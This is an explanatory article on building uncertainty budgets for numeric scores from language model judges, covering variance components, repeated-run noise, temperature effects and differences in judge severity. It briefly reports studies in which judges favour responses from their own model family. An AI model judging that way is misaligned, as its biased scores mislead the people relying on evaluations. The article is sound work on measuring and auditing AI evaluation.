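# Uncertainty budgets for numeric scores given by language model judges

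## What a judge's score measures and what an uncertainty budget contains

A language model judge is a language model that scores the output of another AI system. Developers and testing bodies use judges when there is no answer key that a simple program could check replies against, as with free-form replies to a dangerous request, and when paying people to read every reply would cost too much. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

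Nine countries and the European Union run NAAIMES, a joint network on AI testing. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises evaluators to check judges against human ratings on a representative sample and to report standard errors or intervals with their results. But according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), evaluations that use a judge typically report a score without an interval.

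An uncertainty budget is an established tool in metrology, the science of measurement. It is a table in which a laboratory lists every known source of doubt about a measured number, the size of each, and how they combine. Calibration laboratories draw up such tables for thermometers and weights. To do the same for a judge's score, we first have to ask how the judge produces the number and what the number measures.

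### From a response to a number

Suppose a tester wants a harm rating from 1 to 10 for a chatbot. The chatbot is the system under test. The tester sends it a test case, such as a request for help getting into someone else's email account, and records the response. The test case and response together make one item. The tester also writes a rubric, which describes what a response must contain to earn each rating. For example, a clear refusal might earn a 1 and complete working instructions a 10.

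Next, a program puts the rubric, the test case and the response into one prompt and sends it to a language model, with an instruction to give the rating in a fixed format. The model writes its rating, often after a short explanation, and a parser extracts the number. NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*, a manual page for the company's testing software, describes the same sequence. The tester repeats these steps for every item and averages the scores. Here "judge" means the language model together with its prompt and settings, since changing any of these can change the rating.

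Small choices in parsing and averaging affect the result. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short answers to 15 science questions against checklists of ten elements. The parser could not read the output for 30 answers, all to three of the questions. Two of those questions lost all 14 answers, so the resulting figures described only 13 questions. Averaging also discards information. Nine items rated 1 and one rated 10 have a mean of 1.9, and so do nine items rated 2 and one rated 1. For risk assessment, NAAIMES suggests worst-case statistics as an alternative to the mean.

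The tester could instead have shown the judge two responses to the same test case and asked which was better. Zheng and colleagues call this pairwise comparison and call rating one response at a time single answer grading. Pairwise comparison can detect differences too small to show in separate ratings, and they expected its results to change less when the judge model is replaced. But comparing every pair of systems takes 45 pairings for ten systems and 190 for twenty. A worse drawback for safety work is that pairwise comparison only ranks systems, and the safest of five may still be too dangerous to release. Checking a limit such as "mean harm rating below 3" requires rating each system on its own, so an uncertainty budget for a harm rating applies to single answer grading.

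### Three quantities behind one average

In metrology, the measurand is the quantity that a measurement aims to find. The field's standard text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), better known by its subtitle, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM).

A measurand must be defined in enough detail for the accuracy required. JCGM (2008) gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. "The length of the bar" is a sufficient definition for a measurement to the nearest millimetre. For a measurement to the nearest micrometre, the definition must also specify the temperature and air pressure, and omitting them adds another source of uncertainty.

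"The harm rating of this chatbot" defines the quantity being measured only coarsely. Suppose the mean score over 200 items is 4.2. That number could be an estimate of the mean this judge would give the same responses over unlimited repeated runs. Run-to-run noise is then the only source of uncertainty, and the result describes one judge model with one prompt.

Few readers care about the opinion of one model version. If a tester picked it because it was cheap and hopes another sensible choice would have given much the same score, the measurand is the mean over all acceptable judges. This requires a rule for which judges are acceptable, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025) proposes one with two steps. First, a judge's scores must correlate with the human consensus at 0.80 or more. Second, its average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, must lie within one standard deviation of the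 0.801 that people reach with each other. A stricter rule would admit fewer judges and slightly change the measurand.

The 4.2 could also stand for the mean rating that a panel of people would give. Most readers of a safety evaluation probably assume this, since the judge is there to save the cost of the panel. This meaning also needs the most definition, because the tester has to specify who is on the panel, what training they have and which rubric they read. The panel members may well disagree, so *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) targets the whole distribution of labels across a pool of experts. It separates the spread of that distribution, which belongs to the item and can't be removed by further labelling, from the judge's uncertainty about where the distribution lies. The GUM allows for this. When only a distribution can represent the thing of interest,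 JCGM treats the quantities that describe the distribution as the measurands. A tester can therefore choose the panel's mean as the measurand, or the share of the panel that would rate a response 8 or higher, and disagreement within the panel becomes part of what the tester is measuring.

The choice between these measurands can matter more than the statistical noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a case that uses an answer key instead of the panel. Gemma 3, the system under test, answered a set of maths questions, and two judges marked its answers right or wrong.

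| Source of the figure | Accuracy of Gemma 3 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: Mistral Large | 0.776 | 0.749 to 0.802 |
| Judge: Gemma 4 31B | 0.710 | 0.679 to 0.741 |
| Answer key | 0.738 | |

The two intervals do not overlap. Each is a reasonable estimate of how often its own judge marks Gemma 3 correct. But the Mistral Large interval does not contain Gemma 3's true rate of correct answers, and a reader cannot tell this from the interval alone.

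Each of these measurands has a narrow version, which covers only the items the tester used, and a wide version, which covers all the similar items the tester might have used. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the narrow version "benchmark accuracy" and the wide version "generalized accuracy". The wide version has the larger uncertainty because the choice of items adds to it. In the comparison of language models that accompanies *New Report*, the announcement of the work by the US standards agency NIST, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not in the wider population of questions.

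### Error and uncertainty

The GUM began with a 1977 request from the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, for a common way to state uncertainty. The committee's staff bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories. Almost all of the 21 that replied wanted an agreed method, but they disagreed on which one. In 1980 an expert group agreed on an outline of a method, which the GUM expands into a full procedure.

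The GUM defines error as the difference between the measured value and the true value. Nobody can know the error exactly, because that would require knowing the true value. Uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand given the evidence. A result can happen to be very close to the true value and still have a large uncertainty.

When a laboratory knows that its instrument reads high by a certain amount, JCGM expects it to subtract that amount and budget for the remaining uncertainty in the correction. Widening the interval to cover a known bias is poor practice. In Zhu's experiment, the judge credited answers with an average of 0.46 too many elements out of ten. A tester who knew this would subtract 0.46 and budget only for the uncertainty in that figure, since the true average excess might be, say, 0.3.

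JCGM wrote the 2008 text mainly for well-defined physical quantities. Its newer introduction, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), also allows a measurement to be a computational process and the measured property to belong to a virtual object. But it requires a comparison with a measurement standard somewhere in the process, and a harm rating has no unit or reference standard. The nearest equivalent is a calibration set of items that both people and the judge have scored. The GUM's arithmetic works without a calibration set if the claim is only about the ratings that judges give, because it only combines variances. A claim about harm as people rate it needs the calibration set and can be no better than the human ratings in it.

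### A budget with two rows

A standard uncertainty, written u, is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The GUM allows two ways of finding it. Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations. For example, the mean of n independent readings has a standard uncertainty of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the readings. Type B evaluation uses any other information, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or a reasoned bound. If a value is known only to lie within ±a of the estimate, with every point equally likely, then u = a/√3.

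The labels Type A and Type B describe how someone estimated an uncertainty, not whether the error is random or systematic. A Type B estimate can be as reliable as a Type A estimate, because a standard deviation calculated from repeated readings is itself uncertain, by about 24% with ten readings and about 10% with fifty.

UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body for laboratories, works through a simple example in *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024). Someone reads a digital room thermometer five times and gets 23.0, 23.4, 23.1, 23.6 and 22.9 °C, a mean of 23.2 °C. The display changes in steps of 0.1 °C, so rounding can make each reading wrong by up to 0.05 °C either way.

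| Source | Evaluation | Basis | Standard uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between readings | Type A | 0.2915 °C ÷ √5 | 0.1304 °C |
| Rounding of the display | Type B | 0.05 °C ÷ √3 | 0.0289 °C |
| Combined | | √(0.1304² + 0.0289²) | 0.134 °C |

The last line uses the root-sum-of-squares rule, which holds for independent sources: square each standard uncertainty, add, and take the square root. In general form it reads

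u_c² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + … + c_N²u_N²

where u_c is the combined standard uncertainty and each c, the sensitivity coefficient, is the amount by which the result moves when that input moves by one unit. Here both coefficients are 1. Squaring favours the large rows. Rounding barely matters in this budget, and even a row one third the size of the largest would raise the total by only about 5%.

To state an interval, the laboratory multiplies u_c by a coverage factor k and calls the product the expanded uncertainty, U. With k = 2, the interval covers the true value about 95% of the time, provided that the distribution is close to normal and u_c rests on enough data. Five readings are too few, so the correction that UKAS prescribes for small samples raises k to about 2.8 here. The result is 23.2 ± 0.37 °C, compared with ± 0.27 °C for k = 2.

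A real budget for this thermometer would have more rows. UKAS also asks about the calibration certificate, drift since the last calibration and the warmth of the hand holding the instrument. The five readings give no information about the first two. A thermometer that reads a degree too high will do so all five times, just as a lenient judge will be lenient on every repeated run.

### When sources are not independent

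If two inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction, the sum needs an extra term for each such pair, 2·c₁c₂·u₁u₂·r, where r is the correlation between them. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series to make 10,000 ohms. Each was calibrated against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Root-sum-of-squares without the extra terms gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms. The correct uncertainty is 1 ohm, because if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off together and their errors add.

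A judge that scores every item is like the standard resistor. Any harshness in its scoring affects all 200 scores, so averaging them does not reduce it.

### Variance components

A tester has to vary both the judges and the items to find out how much of the variation in scores comes from each. In the invented table below, three judges each score the same three items once.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Item mean |
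|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Item 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Item 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge mean | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The items differ, with means of 3, 5 and 7. The judges also differ, with A averaging one point below the overall mean of 5 and C one point above. If only these differences affected the scores, Judge A would have given item 2 a 4, one point below the item's mean of 5, but it gave a 3. Judge B, whose average equals the overall mean, would have given item 2 a 5, but it gave a 6. Variation that arises only from a particular combination of judge and item is called an interaction. With one run per cell, it can't be distinguished from run-to-run noise, but a second run of the whole table would separate the two.

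Analysis of variance, the standard technique for such tables, turns the pattern into variance components, the part of the variation that belongs to each source. They come to 3.67 for items, 0.67 for judges, and 1.00 for interaction and noise together. (Nine scores are far too few for a serious estimate.) For a mean over I items and J judges, the uncertainty then follows:

u² = 3.67/I + 0.67/J + 1.00/(I × J)

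With one judge and 100 items, u is 0.84 points. Increasing the number of items to 10,000 reduces u only to 0.82, because more items don't reduce the judge component. Using three judges on 100 items reduces it to 0.51. These figures assume that the measurand is the mean over acceptable judges. If the tester only wants to know what this one judge would give across similar items, the judge's general harshness is part of the measurand. Its term then drops out of the budget, and u for the same scores on 100 items falls from 0.84 to 0.22.

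Interactions between judge and system matter most when a tester compares systems. If a judge scores every system one point too low, the error cancels in the difference between two systems' scores, but if it scores only one of them a point too low, the difference is off by the full point.

Educational testing addressed the same problem for examiners scoring essays. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the usual modern reference. The theory splits the single error term of classical test theory into components for each facet the study varies, such as raters, tasks and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and language model raters of a Chinese language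 exam. In generalizability theory, a variance component divided by the number of observations equals the square of u in a metrologist's Type A row, so the components can be entered in an uncertainty budget with little extra work.

Published uncertainty components for judges can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small and now old OpenAI models rated responses to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and variation within questions accounted for the other 44.7%. The paper attributes the within-question variance to randomness in the judge's output, but some of it is probably a difference between the judges, because the error shares reported for the two judges separately are about 42% and 23%, both below the pooled figure.

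A study can't estimate a variance component for a facet it didn't vary, and Zhu shows how easily a reliability statistic can hide this. KR-20, a coefficient of internal consistency from classical test theory, was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 on error-free reference verdicts for the same answers. In simulations with that error rate held fixed, changing only the mix of answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The coefficient mostly described the set of answers, because one judge under one prompt contributes no variance of its own.

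### The empty budget

In a budget for a judge score, every row is in points on the rating scale and its effect is added to or subtracted from the score, so every sensitivity coefficient is 1. The GUM cautions against counting an effect twice. The spread of scores across items already contains some run-to-run noise, so a separate row for that noise would inflate the total. The GUM also cautions that an empty row does not mean an effect is zero, because an unrecognised effect still adds to the error without changing the stated uncertainty.

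| Source of uncertainty | What varies | When the row is needed | Evaluation | u (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The same judge scores the same items again | Always | Type A | |
| Test items | Which test cases the tester happened to use | The claim reaches beyond those items | Type A | |
| Judge model | Which acceptable model does the scoring | The measurand is the mean over acceptable judges | Type A | |
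| Prompt wording, rating scale and order of presentation | Acceptable ways of putting the question | The measurand is the mean over acceptable judges | Type A | |
| Systematic error against human labels | The size of the correction from the calibration set | The measurand is a human panel's rating | Type A, with Type B for flaws in the labels | |
| Drift | The judge's scores for the same items over time | Time has passed since calibration, or scores from different dates meet | Type A or B | |
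| Interactions | For example, one judge's harshness on one system | Comparing systems, or applying a correction found on another system | Type A | |
| Combined standard uncertainty u_c | | | Root sum of squares, plus correlation terms | |
| Expanded uncertainty U | | | k × u_c | |

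## Noise from repeated runs and from a limited set of test items

A tester who repeats an evaluation rarely gets exactly the same mean score. The judge may give the same response a different rating. The system under test may answer the same prompt differently, refusing once and complying the next time. If the tester writes new test cases, some will draw worse responses than the old ones.

Let the variance components be σ_I² between test cases, σ_R² between one system's responses to the same test case, and σ_J² between one judge's ratings of the same response. Suppose the tester uses N test cases, collects R responses to each and has the judge rate each response K times.

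| Source | Standard error of the mean | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test cases | σ_I/√N | More test cases |
| The system's responses | σ_R/√(N × R) | More test cases, or more responses to each |
| The judge's ratings | σ_J/√(N × R × K) | More test cases, more responses or more ratings |

The three sources are independent, so their standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The next table shows the results for a harm rating from 1 to 10, with σ_I = 2, σ_R = 1 and σ_J = 0.6. The first two values are invented, and the third is close to a published figure. The standard error for a claim about only these test cases omits the σ_I term, and the standard error for a claim about only these particular responses omits the σ_R term as well.

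| Design | Judge calls | u, similar test cases | u, these test cases | u, these responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 test cases, one response, one rating | 200 | 0.164 | 0.082 | 0.042 |
| 200 test cases, one response, ten ratings | 2,000 | 0.159 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| 200 test cases, ten responses, one rating | 2,000 | 0.144 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| 2,000 test cases, one response, one rating | 2,000 | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.013 |

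If the claim extends to test cases similar to those used, collecting ten ratings per response barely reduces the uncertainty, while using ten times as many test cases cuts it by two thirds. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a single rating per response was the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls at every budget examined. That result does not account for the cost of writing good test cases, which may be far higher than the cost of the calls.

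When each test case has one response and one rating, the standard deviation of the 200 scores already includes all three components, so the budget needs no separate row for repeated runs. Dividing that standard deviation by √200 gives the 0.164 in the first row. The tester needs repeat ratings only to support a narrower claim or to find out which component is largest.

### Miller's error bars

The division by √N comes from survey statistics. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to apply it to language model tests when most published results had no error bars. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool, and the score on each question as the model's average score on that question plus random noise. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

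Asking each question repeatedly reduces the noise but not the differences between questions. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The differences between questions then contribute 1/12 to the variance, and noise contributes 1/6. Asking twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

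The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but test cases often come in families of related items. A safety tester might take 20 dangerous requests and write each in ten wordings designed to get around the system's refusals. If the system refuses one wording, it will probably refuse several others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of scores within a family. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it was 1.88 times the simple one. In the safety example, a correlation of 0.5 within families would multiply the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3, so the 200 items would give about as much precision as 36 independent ones.

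Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept Miller's kind of interval for tests with thousands of questions but argue that it fails below a few hundred. Safety tests can produce an extreme case. If a judge marks all 50 responses harmless, the standard deviation of the scores is zero, and so is the width of the interval. Yet a system that gives a harmful response 5% of the time would produce 50 harmless ones in a row about 8% of the time.

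When two systems answer the same test cases, the tester can take the difference in scores on each case and apply the formula to those differences. This pairing cancels out the difficulty that a case poses to both systems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for significance without pairing and 8 with it. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain for judge scores could be different.

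Miller's model has no term for a judge. If a judge supplies the scores, the random part of the model includes the judge's run-to-run noise as well as the system's, and the standard error covers both. But the standard error does not capture a judge's general harshness, which leaves the spread of scores unchanged. Anand estimates that intervals based only on the choice of items would need to be 1.3 to 2.8 times as wide to account for the choice of judge as well.

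### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how the software picks one. At temperature 1 the software draws at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gets the same rating every time.

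Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't make a judge's results identical across runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform, with the model versions fixed. The judges compared pairs of responses to the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini as the judge at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and its numeric scores still varied.

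Part of the cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Rounding alone, however, would produce the same error every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gave identical results. According to the lab, outputs vary because servers handle requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny change in the result can swap their ranking, and the rest of the judge's output may then differ. Ayyagari considers this a likely source of the flips but did not test it.

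The lab has published code that makes the results independent of batch size, so a tester who runs an open-weight judge on their own machines can avoid the problem. Customers of a hosted model usually have no such control. Some can't even choose the temperature. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests that set it to zero.

Perfect repeatability would not make a rating more accurate. Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of rating a given response 6 and a 45% chance of rating it 8. Its average rating over many runs at temperature 1 would be 6.9. At temperature zero it writes 6 every time, and the tester can't see that 8 was almost as likely. If the judge writes its rating as a single token with no explanation first, and the provider reveals the token probabilities, the tester can calculate the 6.9 from one call. Miller recommends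 the same approach for multiple-choice tests.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature of the system under test to reduce noise. In the example where the chance of a right answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every other chance into a certain failure. The variance between repeated runs falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, the old total, and the tester can no longer average any of it away by asking the same questions again. Wang found much the same in real data from CRUXEval, a coding test, where the total noise was similar at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8 and only the split between its two parts changed.

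Lowering the temperature can also shift the mean. In Miller's example, if the chances of a correct answer range from one third to 1, the true average is 0.67 at temperature 1 and 0.75 at temperature 0. This could matter a great deal for a safety test, because a chatbot that complies with a dangerous request one time in twenty at the higher temperature the public uses may refuse it every time at temperature 0.

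### How much judges vary between runs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judges rated each response 50 times at temperature 1, and 44.7% of the variance in scores lay within questions. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to consistent differences between responses rather than noise, was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini.

These shares depend on the responses as much as on the judges. The study deliberately used pairs of good responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so there was little real difference for the judges to detect. The standard deviation within questions was about 0.60 points, and the standard deviation between questions works out at about 0.67 points. If the responses had ranged from refusals to working instructions, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up about 8% of the variance. An uncertainty budget should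 therefore use the within-question standard deviation of 0.60 points rather than the 44.7% share.

In MÖVE, Dalerci and colleagues had their judge score 200 items per task ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the mean over those items were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the standard deviation for a single item was 0.043 to 0.054. Most of MÖVE's large apparent advantage in steadiness over the other study disappears when both are converted to a scale from 1 to 10.

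| On a scale from 1 to 10 | *The Coin Flip Judge?* | MÖVE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a single rating | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Width of the 95% interval for a mean over 200 items | 0.17 (calculated) | 0.08 to 0.19 |

The tasks and temperatures differ, so the match is partly luck. Still, a judge's scores can be quite noisy on each item while their mean stays steady.

The same caution applies to *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which tested judges on whether an AI agent had called the right software tools. Raising one judge's temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 and 1.0 changed its agreement with a rule-based scorer by at most 0.6 percentage points, and a second judge's by at most 0.25. Each percentage is a mean over roughly 3,770 records. Even if the agreement on a single record varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, two such means would typically differ by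 only about half a point. The result shows that temperature barely affects average agreement, but it is only weak evidence of how repeatable individual scores are.

Temperature affects how much individual scores vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The judge's mean scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures.

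How much a verdict varies between repeated runs also depends on the judge model and the task. Ayyagari's most and least stable judges differed by a factor of about 40. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, when the judges had to pick the better of two responses, the average flip rate was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions, mostly those about knowledge, role play and extracting information. It was 23.6% on the other 15, which were mostly about coding, writing and reasoning.

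Newer judges may vary less between runs. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), replacing stored replies with fresh ones changed 7 of 1,152 item scores for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. None changed for Gemma 4 26B, which ran at temperature zero. Most of the stored replies came from an earlier form of the request, so these changes may not all be run-to-run noise.

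For a mean over a few hundred items, the judge's run-to-run noise is usually a small part of the uncertainty budget. Ayyagari reached a similar conclusion about rankings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard were too close to separate, mainly because the set of prompts was limited. Run-to-run noise matters more for worst-case statistics, because the highest of 200 single ratings is likely to be one that noise pushed upwards. A tester who reports the worst response should have the judge rate the highest-rated responses again.

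### Measuring the noise, and a cache that hid it

To fill in the row for repeated runs, a tester can have the judge rate each of 50 responses ten times. The average of the 50 variances estimates σ_J², and σ_J divided by √N is the uncertainty for a mean over N items with one rating each. Running the whole test a few times and measuring how much the mean moves wastes most of the information. In Wang's simulation, with 100 yes-or-no questions and five runs, the variance estimated from the five means was about 500 times as variable as the one estimated question by question. The question-by-question method assumes, however, that the noise is independent across items.

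The judge also has to produce a new score on each repeat. Anand planned to have nine judges score every response three times and sent the requests through a gateway, a service that passes them on to the companies running the models. The gateway cached earlier replies. At first, it answered 99.8% of the repeat requests with the stored reply, identical to the last byte, instead of running the judge again, so the estimated run-to-run noise was zero.

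A blank row would have shown that nobody had measured the noise, but this zero looked like a finding. Few readers could catch such an error in published work, since only about a fifth of the 227 papers in Anand's audit state whether the evaluation ran more than once. Anand noticed the error because the log included each reply's identifier. When a judge generates the same text again, the new reply has a new identifier, whereas a cached reply keeps the old one.

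## Differences between judge models

Two judges can give the same responses very different scores under the same rubric. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges marked essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart. On a second collection of essays, the spread in the judges' severity was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) also found differences in severity among models that rated coding agents' failures from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give higher ratings, and Claude models tended to give lower ones.

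Repeated runs of one judge can't show how judges differ. The tester has to run other judges too, then check whether they disagree about everything or only about particular systems and test cases.

### Severity and interaction

A judge's severity is how harshly it scores on average across all systems and test cases. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 questions of the MT-Bench benchmark, then had the same models rate all the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the mean scores for three of the systems under four of the judges.

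| System under test | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.20 | 8.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.67 | 7.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.16 | 5.99 | 6.09 | 8.02 |
| Gemini minus GPT | 0.17 | 0.19 | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Gemini minus Qwen | 2.72 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 0.00 |

The Gemini judge scored each of these systems about 1.2 points higher than the Claude judge did, but the two judges give almost the same differences between systems because the 1.2 points cancel in the subtraction. Unlike them, the GPT judge ranked GPT-5.2 above Gemini 3 Flash, and correcting for its general severity would not change that order. The Qwen judge rated all five systems between 7.87 and 8.02, so a tester who used it alone would have concluded that a small model was as good as the best.

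Anand's model of a score shows which disagreements cancel. For system s, test case i and judge j, it reads

X = μ + ν_s + ν_i + ν_j + ν_si + ν_sj + ν_ij + ν_sij + noise

Here μ is the overall mean. The terms with one subscript letter are main effects, which describe how well the system does, how high the test case tends to score and how lenient the judge is. The terms with two or three subscript letters are interactions. If one judge scores systems A and B on the same test cases, then μ, ν_i, ν_j and ν_ij are the same for both systems and cancel in the difference between their scores. The term ν_sj differs between A and B, so it remains.

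| What the judges disagree about | Effect on a score checked against a limit | Effect on the difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (severity, ν_j) | Stays in full | Cancels |
| A test case, whichever system answers it (ν_ij) | Shrinks with more test cases | Cancels |
| A system (ν_sj) | Stays in full | Stays in full |
| One system's response to one test case (ν_sij) | Shrinks with more test cases | Shrinks with more test cases |

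A judge's bias can cancel out when comparing systems, but not when checking a score against a fixed safety limit such as "mean harm rating below 3". A judge that rates harm one point too low can pass a system that should fail, even if it ranks every system correctly.

Severity also cancels only if it shifts all scores by the same amount, which is impossible near the end of a scale. The Gemini judge gave two systems 9.88 and 9.71 out of 10, which left little room to show that one was better. One remedy is the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each rater a severity on a log-odds scale that has no top or bottom. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied it to language models that rate hateful comments.

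The GPT judge's preference for GPT-5.2 looks like favouritism, and several studies have found judges that favour their own family, meaning models from the same developer. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, fitted a statistical model to 7,489 verdicts, adjusting for each judge's strictness and each system's tendency to give unacceptable responses. Judges were still a little less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight answers to each medical question. They placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did.

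Claude and GPT judges favoured models from their own families in *Play Favorites* (2025), but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a judge's own output. It also cites a test of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In Anand's data, self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the system-by-judge variance. Not using a judge to score models from its own family is therefore sensible, but most of the system-by-judge interaction will remain.

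### The ceiling with a single judge

Faced with an uncertain score, most testers would add test cases. Anand showed that this has a limit when there is only one judge. The argument uses a reliability coefficient from generalizability theory, which is the share of the variance in systems' measured scores that comes from consistent differences between the systems:

reliability = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_δ²)

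The error variance σ_δ² contains the terms that do not cancel in a comparison. With n_i test cases, n_j judges and n_r ratings of each response by each judge, it is

σ_δ² = σ_si²/n_i + σ_sj²/n_j + σ_sij²/(n_i × n_j) + σ_e²/(n_i × n_j × n_r)

where σ_e² is the run-to-run noise. Now set n_j to 1 and let n_i grow without limit. The first, third and fourth terms shrink to zero because each has n_i in its denominator. The system-by-judge term has no n_i, so it stays at σ_sj², and

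reliability → σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Anand calls this value the ceiling. The algebra is standard in educational testing, and Anand's contribution was to measure the ceiling for benchmarks that people use.

The study covered 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The test cases came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely. The analysis used about 350,000 judgments.

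On the MT-Bench questions, σ_s² was 0.044 and the ceiling was 0.600, so σ_sj² was about 0.029. The next table shows what different designs would achieve with these values. Two systems' scores must differ by more than the smallest detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2σ_δ²), for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Anand reports the whole first row and the 0.54 points in the second, and the other figures follow from the same variances.

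| Judges | Test cases | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Three judges on 30 test cases give each system 90 ratings and do better than one judge giving it 3,000. This is because the system-by-judge effect, which has a variance of 0.029, is drawn once for each judge and system, so having the same judge read more responses does not reduce it. These results apply to judges that score one response at a time, but Anand found a much higher ceiling when judges chose between two responses.

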